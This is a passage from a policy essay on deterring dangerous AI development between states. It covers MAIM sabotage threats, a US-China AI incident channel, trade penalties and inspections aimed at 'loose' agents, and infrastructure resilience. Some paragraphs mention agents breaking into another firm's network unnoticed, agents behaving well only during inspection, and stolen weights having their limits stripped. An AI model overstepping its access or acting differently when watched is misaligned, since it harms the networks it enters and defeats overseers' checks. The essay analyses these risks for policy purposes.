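A threat made before publication would have a better chance. An identifiable company publishes the model on a known date, and foreign experts can test it. Publication would be a much clearer red line than erosion and perhaps a clearer one than recursion. But some governments like open models. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Chinese experts see them as a long-term advantage in winning influence over the networks that other countries use.

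MAIM could add to the supply of loose designs. Its proponents want projects to stay exposed to rivals, and Delaney notes that anyone who favors MAIM should oppose raising security to the highest level, since rivals need to see into the projects. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending the MAIM paper, described stealing a rival's weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That may be sound strategy between states, but it gives the model to one more organization that can strip out its limits. MAIM is compatible with some security, because security good enough to stop criminals can still let in a determined intelligence service.

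Trade also weakens the threat. Companies in many countries use the same few AI services, so an attacker would probably hurt its friends and its own exporters along with its rival. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid a destructive program, later named NotPetya, in Ukrainian tax software. It spread through company networks around the world, crippled the Danish shipping firm Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. A state that sabotaged a widely used agent service could expect similar damage to its friends and its own companies, and its rival would know that. Trade does allow another kind of pressure, because a country that buys these services can stop buying them.

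### What governments have done so far

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article by MAIM's proponents for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become the default once nations recognize it, and urges the United States to make its position on rival projects clear. By December 2026, no government had publicly adopted MAIM, declared that it would sabotage a rival's AI project for crossing a stated line, or acknowledged such an attack. Covert sabotage may have happened, but a red line can't deter rivals who don't know about it.

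MIRI asked in 2025 why states weren't already threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from imposing export controls. Mazarr answers that neither side sees the contest in those terms. American officials assume the United States is ahead and will stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, the two governments are paying more attention to deployment than to any single moment of danger, but they see deployment as a competition to win.

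In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Neither the voluntary accord with AI companies nor the Super Intelligence Force, which followed within weeks, set a limit that a foreign government could enforce.

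An incident channel between governments may matter more for deployed agents than MAIM. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could tell the Chinese government before it concluded that it was under attack. That would help only if the company noticed in time, which OpenAI did not. The channel also wouldn't make careless agents less profitable.

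### Tools that could reach deployment

Governments can make access to their markets conditional on how foreign companies behave. If a group of countries bans loose agents only within its borders, companies can still sell them elsewhere, where they will keep spreading. The ban does more if a company caught selling a loose design anywhere loses the whole group's business. Suppose the group makes up 40% of the market and inspectors catch one loose design in four each generation. The average cut in spread is then 10%, just over the 9% that reverses selection in the two-design example.

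Aviation provides a precedent for putting pressure on the regulator instead of the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. In January 2014 it found India's oversight inadequate, which prevented Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The United States did not threaten sabotage. The penalty fell on something India wanted, India knew how to end it, and the United States ended it when India complied, so Schelling's conditions held for thousands of ordinary flights.

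Schelling would not quite call this deterrence, because the aim was to make India act, not to keep it from acting. He called this compellence and thought it usually harder, since the other side has to give in visibly. MIRI defines deterrence more loosely, as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive, and gives economic sanctions as an example. A trade penalty for loose agents would count under that definition, but it has little in common with MAIM except the word "deterrence".

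The same method would work less well against the United States or China, whose markets are large enough for them to retaliate. It also needs a standard to enforce. Governments could agree on agent IDs, records that an investigator can read, and who pays when an agent causes damage abroad. Companies that operate in many countries might welcome one set of rules. But a shared standard is not itself a threat, and a firm gains from secretly breaking this one, so somebody has to check compliance.

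The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that rivals can inspect private industry. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, and members may not trade certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. An AI agent is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, because it may behave well during the visit and its developer may replace it three months later. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that Washington and Beijing both wrongly treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology and the real contest is over industrial inputs.

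MIRI would rather put the red line at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres. Chips can be counted, so such a limit is easier to monitor than an intelligence recursion. It would reach deployed agents indirectly, by making them scarcer and more expensive, and could lengthen the time between generations if developers had less computing power for new versions. It wouldn't favor strict designs over loose ones, and MIRI acknowledges that it would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI.

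A country can also make its AI projects harder to sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose to deter conflict by making the AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption. Mazarr wants states to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and also wants broad protection of infrastructure and much better computer security. Both proposals are close to the reverse of MAIM, which depends on projects staying vulnerable. Their effect on agents would be mixed, because dispersed and fortified datacentres would be harder for anyone outside the country to shut down, even when the agents inside were doing damage abroad.

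Better computer security, on the other hand, shrinks a loose agent's advantage over a strict one, because there are fewer systems it can easily break into. RAND argued in July 2026 that even modest advantages in resilience and risk management could let firms or nations that lose the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. The effect would be largest if AI failures spread through supply chains and infrastructure. If governments believed this, rivalry would give them a reason to insist on careful agents, at least where careless ones would do damage at home.
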